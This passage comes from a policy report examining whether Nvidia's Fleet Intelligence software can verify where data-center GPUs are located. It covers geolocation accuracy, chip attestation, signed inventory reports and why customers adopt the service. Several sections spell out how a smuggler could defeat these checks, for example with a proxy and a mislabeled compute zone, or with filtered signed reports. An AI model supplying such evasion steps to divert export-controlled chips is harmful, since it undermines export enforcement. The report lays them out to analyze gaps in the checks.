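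*Server Location Verification and Server Location Pinning* describes a system that uses timing to check the location given by an address lookup. The system picks three servers that surround the claimed location, and each one times its connection to the target and to the other two. Nvidia could test a customer's stated compute zone in the same way, but nothing it has published about the timing shows that it does.

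### How accurate the estimates are

Address lookups usually give the right country for machines whose owners are not trying to hide their location. *Lost in the Prefix* (Nabi, Bliton and colleagues, 2026) compared four databases with 37,302 observations from 175 countries. Each database gave the wrong country in fewer than 1% of cases. The databases were much less accurate about where in a country a machine was. In Asia, 53% to 61% of the estimates were off by more than 100 km, though most of these were still in the right country.

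These figures probably overstate how well the method would verify GPU locations. The observations came from volunteer-hosted measurement devices and from schools. The researchers also removed addresses that appeared in several places, the kind a smuggler would use, because these might belong to VPNs or shared connections.

Marques and Gasser tested whether the locations listed in four IP address databases were physically possible given measured reply times. They used about 2.3 billion measurements from the first half of 2026, made by RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small devices that time connections. On June 30, the last day of the study, between 93.6% and 98.7% of the country estimates for IPv4 addresses (the older format) were possible, depending on the database, compared with 80.7% to 89.0% for the newer IPv6 addresses. Both researchers work for IPinfo, which sells the database that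 scored best.

A location that fits the reply time can still be wrong, because a slow reply rules out almost no locations, so the real error rates may be higher. Marques and Gasser also found signs that household and office connections are easier to locate than the hosting companies and backbone networks that RIPE Atlas often measures. That might explain part of the gap between their results and those of Nabi and colleagues. Data centers are more like the hosting companies and backbone networks than like households and offices.

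How much of this applies to Nvidia depends on its servers. Marques and Gasser had more than 13,000 devices with usable locations and could often measure an address from several directions. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), probably the closest published test to Nvidia's situation, located a rented GPU machine by its reply times to public measurement points. The test accepted the true site but, even with 169 devices responding, rejected only 9 of 11 false ones around the world.

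One of the 169 landmarks also recorded an impossibly fast reply, apparently because its registered location was wrong. The method discarded that measurement because it was inconsistent with the rest. A company with only a handful of landmarks could not rely on a majority to catch such an error, though Nvidia should know exactly where its own servers are.

Published claims about how precisely timing can locate a chip vary widely. IAPS gives a range of about 10 to 1,000 km, depending on the algorithm and other conditions. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites Tech Times, which reports that Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the precision at about 20 miles (32 km) at best. That is too coarse to tell neighboring data centers apart. The Foundation for American Innovation, an advocacy group that supports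 the Chip Security Act, claims a median accuracy of about 60 miles with a dozen or more landmarks, and says this is enough to identify the country almost perfectly.

The claims are compatible, since the result depends heavily on how close the nearest landmark is. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* notes that precision can be very high when the landmark is right beside the device. But a median error of 60 miles does not establish near-perfect country identification. Half of the errors are larger than the median, possibly by a lot, and a 60-mile error matters much more in a place like Hanoi than in Singapore.

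AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites earlier research suggesting that fewer than five hundred landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that a landmark network would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year, which Nvidia could easily afford.

### What Nvidia has not published

Nvidia has not disclosed how many servers it uses for timing or where they are, so outsiders cannot draw the circles for any particular country. It also has not said how often it measures reply times, which end does the timing, or how much time it allows for processing.

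The thresholds are also unknown. Nvidia may apply a strict physical limit, an expected range like the one The Register described, or a score that combines delay with the unnamed "other parameters". A customer whose GPUs failed the test could not tell whether the cause was a slow connection or a badly chosen threshold.

The most important missing figures are the timing test's error rates, meaning how often it fails a chip that is where it should be and how often it passes one that is not. If the test wrongly failed 1% of the 100,000 or more GPUs that the software covers, at least 1,000 lawful chips would be under suspicion. They would probably be concentrated at a few sites, because GPUs in the same data center tend to share an internet connection.

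## How the chip proves its identity

The reply time limits how far away the replying machine can be, but any computer can send a reply. An 8 ms reply to a server in Singapore could come from the GPU that Nvidia sold to a Malaysian company or from a laptop. To locate a particular GPU, the checker needs a reply that only that GPU could have produced.

A chip usually proves its identity with a digital signature. Each chip holds a private key, a secret number it uses to sign messages. Anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature without learning the secret. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* outlines a scheme in which a landmark times the chip's response and checks that the chip's own key signed it. Nvidia's recent data-center GPUs already have such keys, though Nvidia added them for another purpose.

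### Why the chips have keys

Companies have long encrypted data in storage and in transit, but processors normally have to decrypt it to work on it. Confidential computing protects the data during processing by isolating the work, so that even the people who run the server cannot read or alter it. This matters to a company that wants to run a valuable AI model on rented machines. Nvidia introduced the feature for its GPUs with Hopper, according to its white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025).

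Attestation lets a customer confirm that a remote GPU is genuine and running Nvidia's own firmware before sending it secrets. It relies on a key that Nvidia permanently fuses into each GPU's hardware. It also relies on secure boot, in which the GPU loads only Nvidia-signed firmware at startup and the hardware then blocks changes to that firmware until the next reset.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of the feature, describes how the GPU uses its fused secret to sign reports. A device identity certificate identifies the chip as an authentic Nvidia GPU. The GPU combines the secret with measurements of certain firmware to produce a second pair of keys, and signs its reports with the private key from that pair. Each measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint of the firmware that changes if the firmware changes. A GPU with different firmware in the measured parts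 would therefore produce a different key.

### One check, step by step

Fleet Intelligence uses the same technology for routine integrity checks. According to NVIDIA's release post of May 2026 and the company's technical documentation, a check works roughly like this:

1. The agent gets a nonce from Nvidia. A nonce is a fresh random number that the chip must include in its signed answer. NVIDIA gives each server the address of a nonce service when the customer enrolls it.
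2. The agent asks the GPU for a report. The GPU measures its firmware and configuration, adds the nonce and signs the result.
3. The agent sends this evidence, with the GPU's certificates, to the Nvidia Remote Attestation Service (NRAS).
4. NRAS checks that the certificates are valid and lead back to Nvidia, that the signature is genuine, and that the nonce is the right one.
5. NRAS compares the measurements with reference integrity manifests, which are lists of expected values that Nvidia generates when it builds the firmware.
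6. NRAS returns a pass or a fail to Fleet Intelligence, and the customer sees the outcome on the dashboard.

The nonce prevents anyone from passing off an old report as a new one. Intel's attestation service can forward GPU evidence to NRAS, and its documentation describes 32-byte nonces (Intel, 2026). That length allows so many values that the same one will practically never come up twice by chance.

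The certificates form a chain, each signed with the key of the one above it, up to a root that Nvidia controls. This lets NRAS recognize a chip it has never dealt with before. Nvidia can also revoke a certificate, which makes the chip's certificate check fail. This is not the kill switch Reber warned about, because a GPU in ordinary use keeps running whatever the result. Confidential computing is the only mode in which Nvidia requires a GPU to be marked as "ready" for work, and the customer or the customer's control software does the marking.

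By default, the agent runs this check every 24 hours. According to NVIDIA's *Configuration* guide, operators can shorten the interval to as little as five minutes, turn attestation off, or request a check on demand.

### What a result contains

Customers can retrieve the results through Fleet Intelligence's API, the interface that lets their own programs query the service. NVIDIA's *Get detailed node information* lists the fields, and NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* explains what most of them mean. These are the important ones:

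| Field | What it records |
|---|---|
| `x-nvidia-gpu-attestation-report-nonce-match` | Whether the report contains the nonce that the GPU received for this check |
| `x-nvidia-gpu-attestation-report-signature-verified` | Whether the signature on the report is good |
| `x-nvidia-gpu-attestation-report-cert-chain` | Whether the chip's certificates are valid, expired, invalid or revoked |
| `measres` | Whether the measurements match Nvidia's reference values |
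| `x-nvidia-overall-att-result` | Whether the attestation as a whole succeeded |
| `hwmodel` and `ueid` | The GPU model and an identifier for the device |

The separate fields help diagnose a failure. If the signature is valid but the measurements do not match, the chip may be genuine but running firmware that Nvidia's reference values do not cover. A wrong nonce suggests the report belongs to a different check, possibly because of a software fault.

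Intel has published a sample result in which two Blackwell GPUs pass the nonce, signature and measurement checks, and pass overall. The chips' own certificates expire on the last day of 9999, so a GPU effectively keeps its identity for life. Nvidia's definitions are a little out of date, since both Blackwell chips pass a field that is supposed to confirm that the GPU is an Ampere or Hopper model.

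Fleet Intelligence also gives each server a single integrity status, which can be Verified, Unverified, Degraded, Pending, Unsupported or Unknown. The API reference lists these values without defining them. Pending probably means that a check has not finished, and Unsupported probably means that the server's GPUs cannot take part. It is harder to guess which status a server gets when seven of its eight GPUs pass and one fails, because the detailed results are per GPU but the status covers the whole server.

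The sample response in the API reference has the status Verified, even though its overall attestation result is false and its error message reports a nonce mismatch. This is not evidence that Fleet Intelligence marks failed chips as verified, because the sample uses placeholder values to show programmers the format. Elsewhere, it lists the same server's GPU as a T400 in one field and an RTX 4090 in another.

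### Which chips can do it

Confidential computing and attestation in Fleet Intelligence are available on different sets of chips:

| Generation | Confidential computing | Monitoring in Fleet Intelligence | Attestation in Fleet Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ampere | Early version only | Yes, from version 1.4 | No |
| Hopper | Yes | Yes | No |
| Blackwell | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rubin | Yes | Yes | Yes |

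The Ampere entry is based on *About SPDM and Attestation on NVIDIA GPUs apart from the H100 CC?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum. A reply in the thread describes Ampere's protected-memory feature as more of a proof of concept that led up to Hopper.

NVIDIA's *RPM Installation* guide limits attestation in Fleet Intelligence to Blackwell and newer chips, and to systems that are not in confidential-computing mode. Hopper's exclusion seems odd at first, because Nvidia built GPU attestation for that generation. NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* describes the process for a single Blackwell GPU as identical to the one for Hopper, and Intel also supports attestation for both generations.

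Nvidia has not given a direct reason for leaving Hopper out, but that last condition points to one. The agent collects its evidence through a software library called Corelib. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to Corelib explains that it allows attestation without confidential-computing mode, by communicating directly with the GPU's firmware, and lists Blackwell as the only supported architecture. (Rubin is missing from that list, although Nvidia supports it in Fleet Intelligence, so the page may simply be behind.)

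On Hopper, the established way to run attestation uses confidential-computing mode. According to NVIDIA's description of the H100, no confidential-computing features are active when the mode is off. In another forum thread, *GPU authenticity*, a buyer worried that some H100 cards might be counterfeit or refurbished because a warranty sticker sealed one of the screws. The reply said that to check the cards this way, the buyer would need to put the GPU into confidential-computing mode, use an Intel or AMD processor that supports the feature, and set up a protected virtual machine before running the attestation.

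That is a heavy requirement for an operator who only wants to monitor a fleet. The mode also hinders monitoring. On the H100 it disables all performance counters, because they record what the chip is doing and could leak information about the protected work. A service that tracks utilization would therefore have good reason to attest chips in their ordinary mode, and Blackwell is the first generation for which Nvidia's documentation clearly shows support for this.

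It is unclear whether Hopper chips are unable to do the same or Nvidia chose not to support them. Nvidia's attestation toolkit lists a second library for collecting evidence outside confidential-computing mode but does not specify which GPUs the library works with. The Nvidia official's remark to Reuters about Blackwell's extra security features is consistent with a hardware limit but does not prove one.

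Others have traced the abilities behind the location feature to Hopper. Avellar and Grunewald report that someone has already built a rudimentary prototype of location verification on Hopper H100 chips, using the chips' existing ability to authenticate themselves. In a conference talk, Nertney and Gilson (2026), both of Nvidia, likewise traced the company's attestation systems to confidential computing on Hopper and described Fleet Intelligence as a later extension. This fits the product's limits, since Hopper chips can sign reports but Nvidia's monitoring service does not request them.

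The limit matters for export enforcement because it excludes the chips in the Houston smuggling case. The agent can still report a Hopper GPU's serial number, temperature and errors, but Nvidia must then rely on software on the owner's server, without a signature from the chip to confirm the report.

### What a pass proves

A pass is good evidence that a genuine Nvidia GPU signed the report, that the firmware that NRAS checked matched Nvidia's reference values, and that the chip was switched on and able to communicate after Nvidia issued the nonce. With the default settings, the latest pass may be about a day old.

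An inspector could not learn this much by reading a label. In a 2026 case that Avellar and Grunewald describe, prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme included filling a facility with non-working replicas of servers that had already left. The replicas had manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors use serial numbers for screening and confirm a chip's identity by switching it on and attesting it, a check that a dummy server would fail because it has no GPU that can sign anything.

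This proof of identity is reliable only if the private key stays inside the chip, because anyone who has the key can impersonate the chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls protecting the key the main security issue for any location check based on attestation, and says it is unclear how well the H100 does this. The paper predates Fleet Intelligence, which does not attest the H100, so its assessment does not show how well Blackwell chips protect their keys.

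A pass also doesn't show that all the software around the GPU, including the agent, is unmodified. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer reports that verification still succeeded after a change to the Nvidia driver module on the host computer. The developer had assumed that the "driver" measurements covered that module.

The attestation result also doesn't show where the GPU is. None of its fields contains a place or a distance, and the signature would be equally valid in Kuala Lumpur and Shenzhen. Fleet Intelligence records location separately, in a field that belongs to the server.

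### Whether Nvidia times the signed answer

Nvidia can therefore identify a chip and, according to its official, estimate a machine's location from communication delays, but these two abilities are not enough to locate a chip. Suppose a GPU passes attestation in the morning, and that afternoon a machine on the same customer's network responds to a server in Singapore within 8 ms. The machine is near Singapore, but it may not contain the GPU that passed attestation. To show that it does, the server has to time the GPU's signed answer.

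In principle, the nonce makes this possible because the chip cannot sign a report containing the nonce before receiving it. The time between sending the nonce and receiving the signed report therefore includes a full trip to the chip and back. A landmark that timed this exchange would also have to allow for the chip's signing time.

A long signing time is acceptable if it varies little. If a GPU always takes between 5.0 and 5.2 ms to produce its signature, the server can safely subtract 5.0 ms, and the remaining 0.2 ms adds at most 20 km to the radius of the circle. If the GPU takes anywhere from 5 to 50 ms, the server can still subtract only 5 ms, and a slow signature could make the radius 4,500 km too large. Repeating the test would help only if the chip sometimes signs faster.

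Published measurements suggest that full attestation is far too slow and variable for this purpose. *EnclaveX* (2026), which describes a system for running AI confidentially, reports 100 attestation runs on a machine with an H200, with both ends on the same computer to exclude network delays. Attestation took 1.16 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.03 seconds. If a server timed the whole process and subtracted nothing, the distance limit would be about 116,000 km, while no two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart. The standard deviation alone corresponds to roughly 3,100 km, more than the distance from Singapore to Shenzhen.

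Those figures cannot be applied directly to Fleet Intelligence because they include evidence from the server's main processor as well as the GPU, and the test used a Hopper chip in confidential-computing mode. The GPU's signature may account for only a small part of the total. But the figures make it unlikely that Nvidia could get a useful location just by timing an ordinary attestation. It would probably need a shorter exchange designed for timing.

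Avellar and Grunewald propose that chipmakers issue a firmware update that gives each chip a securely stored secret key and a limited interface for answering challenges from landmark servers. They estimate that developing the firmware would cost under $1 million. Nvidia describes the Fleet Intelligence agent as read-only, so the new firmware would have to reach the chips some other way.

Nvidia's public documents describe an attestation that runs daily or on request, but no timed exchange. The agent's configuration guide has no setting for landmarks or reply times. Nvidia's *Troubleshooting* guide includes a ping, but only as a command that an administrator can type to check whether a server can reach Nvidia. The attestation result contains issue and expiry times, but these are whole numbers, which count seconds in this standard format, and one second of round-trip time corresponds to 100,000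 km.

Attestation and the location estimate could still be connected. Nvidia could measure delays on its own servers without mentioning it in a guide for customers, and unnamed sources told Reuters that the location feature would draw on confidential computing. They may have meant a timed signature, or only that the software would attest the chip and separately estimate the server's location. The second reading is safer on the public evidence, and it supports only the weaker claim that a server reporting a genuine GPU appears to be in a certain country.

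One challenge that Nvidia engineers Nertney and Gilson listed in their talk was binding separate components into one trusted system, so that one device cannot stand in for another. They were discussing the GPUs, processors and switches in a large server rack, and the published summary does not mention location. But a location check faces much the same difficulty, because it has to show that the chip that signed and the machine that answered quickly are the same.

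## What the released software records about location

Nvidia released the monitoring service as Fleet Intelligence in May 2026. In its release post, Nvidia describes the service as generally available but still tells readers to request access. The service is free for companies that own or operate Nvidia's data-center GPUs and for tenants who rent them in the cloud.

The post presents Fleet Intelligence as a tool for inventory, health monitoring and integrity checks. Like the December announcement, it does not mention location verification or reply times. The best public evidence of what the product does about location is therefore in its administrator guides, its API reference and the agent's source code.

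### From installation to the dashboard

Fleet Intelligence consists of the agent on the customer's servers and a service that Nvidia hosts. Nvidia built the agent largely from existing tools, including GPUd and Nvidia's own GPU monitoring program, Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM). GPUd's developers drew on years of running GPU clusters at Meta, Alibaba Cloud, Uber and Lepton AI, according to Lepton AI's *GPUd*.

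To add a server, an administrator opens the dashboard and follows an installation wizard, which NVIDIA's *Inventory* guide describes. The wizard supplies commands for installing the agent on Linux or through Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. The administrator also creates an enrollment token, a secret code with an expiry date that the dashboard displays only once, and then runs an enrollment command on the server. NVIDIA's *Usage* guide lists what the command does:

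1. It checks that the server has a supported GPU, a recent enough driver and the other software the agent needs.
2. It checks that the address it has for Nvidia's service uses an encrypted connection.
3. It sends the token to the service and receives a credential for later use.
4. It stores the credential, the addresses to which the agent will send data, and the name of the compute zone if the administrator typed one in.

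The token ties the server to a customer's account, but none of these steps establishes where the server is. Based on the documented steps, the token would work equally well in Shenzhen and Kuala Lumpur.

A server should appear in the dashboard within about five minutes of being enrolled. According to Nvidia's *Architecture* guide, the agent reads the state of the GPUs through the driver and DCGM, and gets information about the processor, memory, disks and network from the server. It then checks the health of each component, makes the results available locally and exports them to Nvidia. Each batch includes a machine identifier, a timestamp, hardware information and the latest measurements, according to the code documentation on pkg.go.dev, a public index of software written in Go.

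By default, the agent exports health data every minute, updates the inventory every hour, and runs attestation once a day. The service analyzes the data and displays it on the dashboard, where customers can look up a single machine, follow its temperature and power use, or run a report on the whole fleet. It keeps the data for 365 days unless the customer chooses another period, according to NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*. Nvidia also gathers anonymous signals about faults from all its customers' machines and plans to use them in models that predict failures.

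### How a server leaves the service

A customer can withdraw a server from Nvidia's service with the command `fleetint unenroll`. The command deletes the credentials and service addresses stored on the server, and the agent exports nothing to Nvidia until someone enrolls the server again. Nvidia suggests using the command when a company retires a machine or needs to fix a login problem.

The agent can also run without the service, in an offline mode that collects data for a set time and writes it to files on the server. This mode suits sites with no internet connection. Nvidia recommends that customers write sample output locally to see what the agent collects. Enrolled customers can also use documented settings to turn off inventory updates, or to leave machine information out of the regular exports while still sending other data.

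When a server is unenrolled, its agent stops reporting to the service. Reports also stop if the server loses power or someone packs it into a shipping container, and the lack of reports alone does not show which of these happened. Nvidia's description of the unenroll command does not mention any notice to the service that the owner chose to leave.

The dashboard shows when each agent last checked in, even if the agent has since stopped reporting. Since version 1.8, it has also charted the share of machines online over the previous ten days. Version 1.7 added an option, off by default, to automatically remove machines that have been offline for a certain time. Removed machines stay in the inventory report with their removal date. If the owner enrolls a machine again, its record keeps the original enrollment date.

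An investigator could use such a gap in the record to decide which servers to ask about. But an offline server sends no new evidence of its location, so whoever reads the record has to notice the gap and get an explanation from the owner.

### Where location appears in the record

Each server's record includes a private IP address, which identifies the server within the customer's own network, and a public IP address, which outside computers normally see. The record also has a location, which can include a country, region, city, latitude and longitude.

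The inventory records this location for the server as a whole, so a server with eight GPUs has eight serial numbers listed beside one location.

The record also includes the name of the server's compute zone, which has its own location with the same five parts. NVIDIA's *Grouping and Tagging* guide says that a zone is meant to represent a region or data center, but that customers may use zones as they see fit. Companies might name their zones after countries (e.g. "Malaysia"), buildings or projects.

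In early versions of Fleet Intelligence, administrators created zones on the dashboard and assigned servers to them by hand. Since version 1.4.2 of the service and version 1.3 of the agent, the agent sends the zone's name to the service. If it has no name to send, the dashboard lists the server as "Unassigned".

The agent passes on the zone name that an administrator supplied with the `--compute-zone` option. NVIDIA's release notes describe this new arrangement as automatic, which could wrongly suggest that the agent works out where it is. If someone enrolls the server again without the option, the agent keeps the old name. A company could therefore move a server from Kuala Lumpur to Jakarta, enroll it again and leave it in the Kuala Lumpur zone by mistake.

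Customers can also edit a zone's location. Nvidia's *Update compute zone* documents an API call that lets an administrator set the zone's country, city, region and coordinates. The call cannot change the zone's name, because the name comes from the agent. Nvidia describes no check that compares the new coordinates with the servers' IP addresses or with anything else.

Letting customers edit the coordinates makes sense because a company usually has more accurate information about its data center's location than any database contains. But for export enforcement, an editable coordinate has the same weakness as a shipping form, since both rely on the customer to report the location truthfully.

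### How Nvidia fills in a server's location

The customer can supply the zone's location. The source of the server's own location is less clear, because the API reference includes the field but no explanation of how the service fills it in.

The service could get the server's location in two ordinary ways. It could look up the server's public IP address in a geolocation database, which often returns a city and coordinates, or it could copy the location of the server's compute zone, which has exactly the same parts. The release notes for version 1.9 give the server's location and the zone's location separate names. This is only weak evidence that one isn't always a copy of the other, because programs often store the same information twice.

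Nvidia's sample record uses placeholder values, so it does not show how the software determines a server's location. It places a server in Baltimore, but gives coordinates about 27 km from the city center and a region name that Amazon uses for its data centers in Northern Virginia. The public IP address is from a block reserved for examples, so it could not have been looked up in a database to get Baltimore.

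NVIDIA's *machineinfo* (2026) documents the part of the agent's source code that describes the machine. The April 28 version, from about two weeks before the release, lists the machine's name, operating system, GPUs, disks, network connections and other details, but has no field for a country or coordinates. A separate function takes the machine's public IP address and uses code from GPUd to look up its provider, presumably the company that runs the cloud or the connection.

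This suggests that Nvidia's service, not the agent, filled in the location, at least in the spring. According to the code index, the latest version of the software no longer contains this package, so Nvidia may have changed how the agent handles the information.

Nvidia's public documentation for Fleet Intelligence does not describe using reply times to locate a server. The full server record has no field for a reply time, and the agent's list of monitoring components has none for latency (communication delay). The package list Nvidia published with the April code has no package for latency or geolocation.

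Two items in the documentation might look like exceptions. The first is a network health check in an older version of GPUd, documented on pkg.go.dev. It could measure delays to servers around the world, and it marked the network as failing if every server took too long to answer. Nvidia does not list this check among Fleet Intelligence's components.

The other is in version 1.5 of the service, which added latency measurements for the path that machine information takes to Nvidia. Nvidia says they are for monitoring performance and troubleshooting the flow of data. The release notes do not connect them with location, and a delay in receiving or processing a batch of data is different from the time a message takes to reach a chip and return.

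The location format would also be poorly suited to a timed estimate. A reply time gives a circle, but the record holds a single point, with no field for a radius, the method used or the time of the estimate. The sample coordinates have four decimal places, which specifies a spot to within about 11 meters, more precision than any reply time over the ordinary internet could justify.

Nvidia could still be making the timing estimate that its official described to Reuters and keeping the results out of customers' records. It would then have two locations for a server, one shown on the customer's dashboard and one that only Nvidia sees. Only the dashboard location appears in the public record of the product.

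### What changed between versions

Several updates to the service affected what it records about location or how customers can share it:

| Version of the service | Relevant change |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | Customers can retrieve their data through an API |
| 1.4.1 and 1.4.2 | The agent supplies the names of compute zones |
| 1.5 | Customers can download inventory reports that Nvidia has signed |
| 1.7 | Customers can have the service remove offline machines automatically |
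| 1.9 | Nvidia renames `geoLocation` to `location` and `integrityCheck` to `verificationCheck` |

Version 1.9 was the newest in the release notes as of September 21, 2026. NVIDIA said the new names were for clarity and consistency with the dashboard. The old names still work, so customers do not have to rewrite their programs immediately. The reference page for inventory reports still uses the old names.

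`verificationCheck` is the old integrity check under a new name, and a server anywhere in the world can pass it. It does not verify the `location` field in the same record, though a reader could easily think it does.

### Signed inventory reports

The inventory report combines the records of many servers into one file, which a customer can download as a CSV, a plain table that opens in any spreadsheet program. Anyone who receives the file has to trust everyone who handled it, because someone could change "Indonesia" to "Malaysia" in a few seconds and leave no obvious sign.

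Since version 1.5, customers have been able to ask for a signed copy of the table. Nvidia's *Reports* guide recommends signed reports for regulatory compliance, audits and supply-chain checks. Nvidia's service generates the table, signs it with a private key and packs the table and signature into one archive. An auditor can download Nvidia's public key and check the signature with a free program called cosign. The check fails if even one character of the table has changed.

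The release notes call the signed report a PDF, but the guide and the API reference describe a CSV file with a separate signature. Customers probably now receive the CSV file, since the guide gives the exact commands for checking it.

According to Nvidia's guide, a successful check shows that Fleet Intelligence produced this exact file and that nobody has altered it since the service signed it. The signature also covers the time the service generated the report. Nvidia does not claim that the signature proves that every statement in the file is true.

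A genuine report can fail the check. Nvidia publishes only its latest public key, so if it replaces a compromised key, old reports will fail when checked against the new one. Nvidia advises the auditor to ask the customer for a fresh copy first. The service should then produce an identical table with a new signature, presumably as long as it still has the underlying data.

A genuine report can also be incomplete. NVIDIA's *Get inventory report* lists filters that let customers limit a report to certain compute zones, groups of servers, tags or periods, which is useful for a large operator that wants to inspect one data center. But a company that had moved two of its 40 enrolled servers to a forbidden country could put those two in a separate zone and request a signed report on the others. The auditor would then receive a list of 38 servers with a valid signature, because the service did produce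 that list.

The report fields that Nvidia documents do not record which filters the customer used. Nvidia also does not keep a public log of the signatures, so an outsider cannot look up whether the same customer generated a longer report. An auditor could reduce this problem by watching the customer generate an unfiltered report and then comparing its serial numbers with sales records. The comparison would still be necessary because even an unfiltered report would omit servers that were never enrolled.

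### One row, field by field

Suppose a cloud company in Malaysia sends an auditor a signed report. One row describes a Blackwell server, and these are five of its entries, with invented values and only the first of the server's serial numbers:

| Field | Value | Who supplied it | What Nvidia's signature adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial number | 1650025001234 | The agent, which read it from the GPU through software on the customer's server | Nobody has swapped the number for another since Nvidia signed the report |
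| Public IP | 198.51.100.24 | The customer's connection or the agent; Nvidia does not specify which | The address is the one in Nvidia's original file |
| Location | Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia | Nvidia does not document the source | Nobody has changed the city or country since Nvidia signed the report |
| Compute zone | `kl-dc-1` | The customer | The name is the one that Nvidia's service had for the server |
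| Attestation status | Verified | Nvidia, after checking evidence that the GPU signed | The auditor can see that the status really came from Nvidia |

The signature is most useful for the attestation status. Nvidia determined that status by checking evidence from the chip, and the auditor did not see the check. Signing the report prevents the customer from changing a failure to a pass before the report reaches the auditor.

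The serial number is good evidence if the customer is honest, but it passes through the driver and the agent on the customer's machine. It can also be wrong by accident, as when a bug before version 1.3 gave some GB200 GPUs duplicate serial numbers in the inventory. The serial number and the signed attestation evidence are in separate fields, and Nvidia does not describe any check that both come from the same chip.

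The public IP address is less tied to the machine. The agent has a setting that sends its traffic through a proxy, a computer that relays it. Many companies use proxies to control which machines can reach the internet. If Nvidia takes the public address from the incoming connection, it will normally see the proxy's address instead of the server's. If the agent reports the address, Nvidia depends on software that the customer controls.

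Suppose the server is really in Shenzhen, but the company enrolls it in the zone `kl-dc-1` and uses a proxy in Kuala Lumpur. The GPU is genuine, so it passes attestation. The service gets Kuala Lumpur as the location whether it looks up the proxy's address or copies the coordinates the company entered for the zone. The row could then be identical to that of a server in Malaysia, and cosign would print "Verified OK" for both.

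A well-designed timing test might expose the difference, but the row has no reply time for the auditor to check.

The same problem can hurt an honest company. If a geolocation database places the company's IP addresses at its Singapore headquarters, the report might list a Malaysian server as being in Singapore. The company could not correct the signed table without invalidating the signature. It would have to explain to the auditor why a report signed by Nvidia gives the wrong country, and support that explanation with other evidence, such as the data center's lease or a site visit.

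## Why customers would or would not install it

A company that doesn't enroll avoids the risk of having to explain to an auditor why a signed report puts its servers in the wrong country. As long as Fleet Intelligence is voluntary, customers need a reason to install it, and some have much better reasons than others.

Price and computing overhead are hardly obstacles. The service is free, and according to Nvidia's usage guide, the agent normally needs under 500 MB of memory and under 1% of processor time, which is very little for a GPU server. Signing up takes a little more effort. *Signing Up for Fleet Intelligence*, also from Nvidia, describes a survey and an application that the company has to approve.

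### What a neocloud gains

Neoclouds probably have the most to gain, because a broken or idle GPU earns them no rent. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at an American supercomputing center, which replaced about 0.45% of its chips a year because of hardware and memory failures. At that rate, a neocloud with 10,000 GPUs would replace about 45 a year. That is not many, but one faulty GPU can stall many working ones, because large AI jobs run on many GPUs at once.

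Idle time may cost more. In rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress puts the price of 1,700 H100-class chips at $42.5 million, or $25,000 each. If better monitoring kept a company's 10,000 chips busy for one more percentage point of the time, the company would gain the equivalent of 100 extra chips, worth $2.5 million. Customers can set Fleet Intelligence to alert them when utilization falls below a chosen level. Nobody has published evidence that the software keeps chips busier, but even a small gain would make it worth trying.

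The firmware checks are useful to companies that rent out whole physical machines, called bare-metal servers, because a tenant with that much access might tamper with the firmware before the next tenant arrives. Attestation could reveal this tampering on Blackwell and newer chips.

The service can also give early notice of theft, because a server stops checking in once someone unplugs it. If the thief connects it to the internet with the agent still enrolled, Nvidia may receive a new network address. But a competent thief would wipe the disks first, removing the agent, so the owner is more likely to learn of the theft than to find out the server's new location.

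Customers might also install Fleet Intelligence to prove compliance. When NVIDIA announced its requirement for foreign neoclouds, it described the software as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. According to Avellar and Grunewald, BIS already requires one group of approved data centers to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. A signed inventory report could save their operators some work.

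Lenders might be interested too. The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose* lists heavy borrowing among the risks neoclouds are taking. A bank that accepts GPUs as security for a loan would want to know that the borrower still has them. But no lender is publicly known to have asked for a Fleet Intelligence report.

One reason to install Fleet Intelligence would be to get export approval faster. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American Nvidia partner with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would adopt the tool if promising to do so helped its customers get approved for GPUs. He also complained that honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance".

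### Who has signed up

Nvidia has named two early users, Lambda and IREN. In a March blog post, Lambda (2026) wrote that it had joined the early access program to help develop telemetry, alerts and integrity checks that would warn of faults before they caused outages. Lambda did not mention location or export controls in the post.

Nvidia's release post in May included a testimonial from Chuan Li, Lambda's chief scientific officer. Li said the service had given Lambda's research team a view of its whole Blackwell and Hopper fleet "with minimal setup", and that its alerts caught both failures and early warning signs. Li did not give failure counts from before and after installation, or report any savings. The post also names IREN but does not quote it. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) adds only that both companies gave feedback on operations.

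Li's statement is reasonable evidence that the product works and that at least one neocloud found it useful. It is weak evidence of how useful it was, because Nvidia chose the quotation and Lambda depends on Nvidia for early access to new hardware.

The only adoption figure is Nvidia's count of more than 100,000 enrolled data-center GPUs. Nvidia published it in the announcement of the requirement for foreign neoclouds, so most of those GPUs were presumably enrolled by choice. But a few companies could account for nearly all of them. Lambda has one site with more than 10,000 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs, about a tenth of the total if it enrolled them all. 100,000 is also no more than the number of H200s that a US license allowed ByteDance alone to buy.

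Nvidia has not published the number of customers, the countries they operate in or the share of eligible GPUs they have enrolled. So the figure does not show whether Fleet Intelligence is popular in places with a high risk of diversion or mainly among American companies that nobody suspects of diverting GPUs.

### Customers with less to gain

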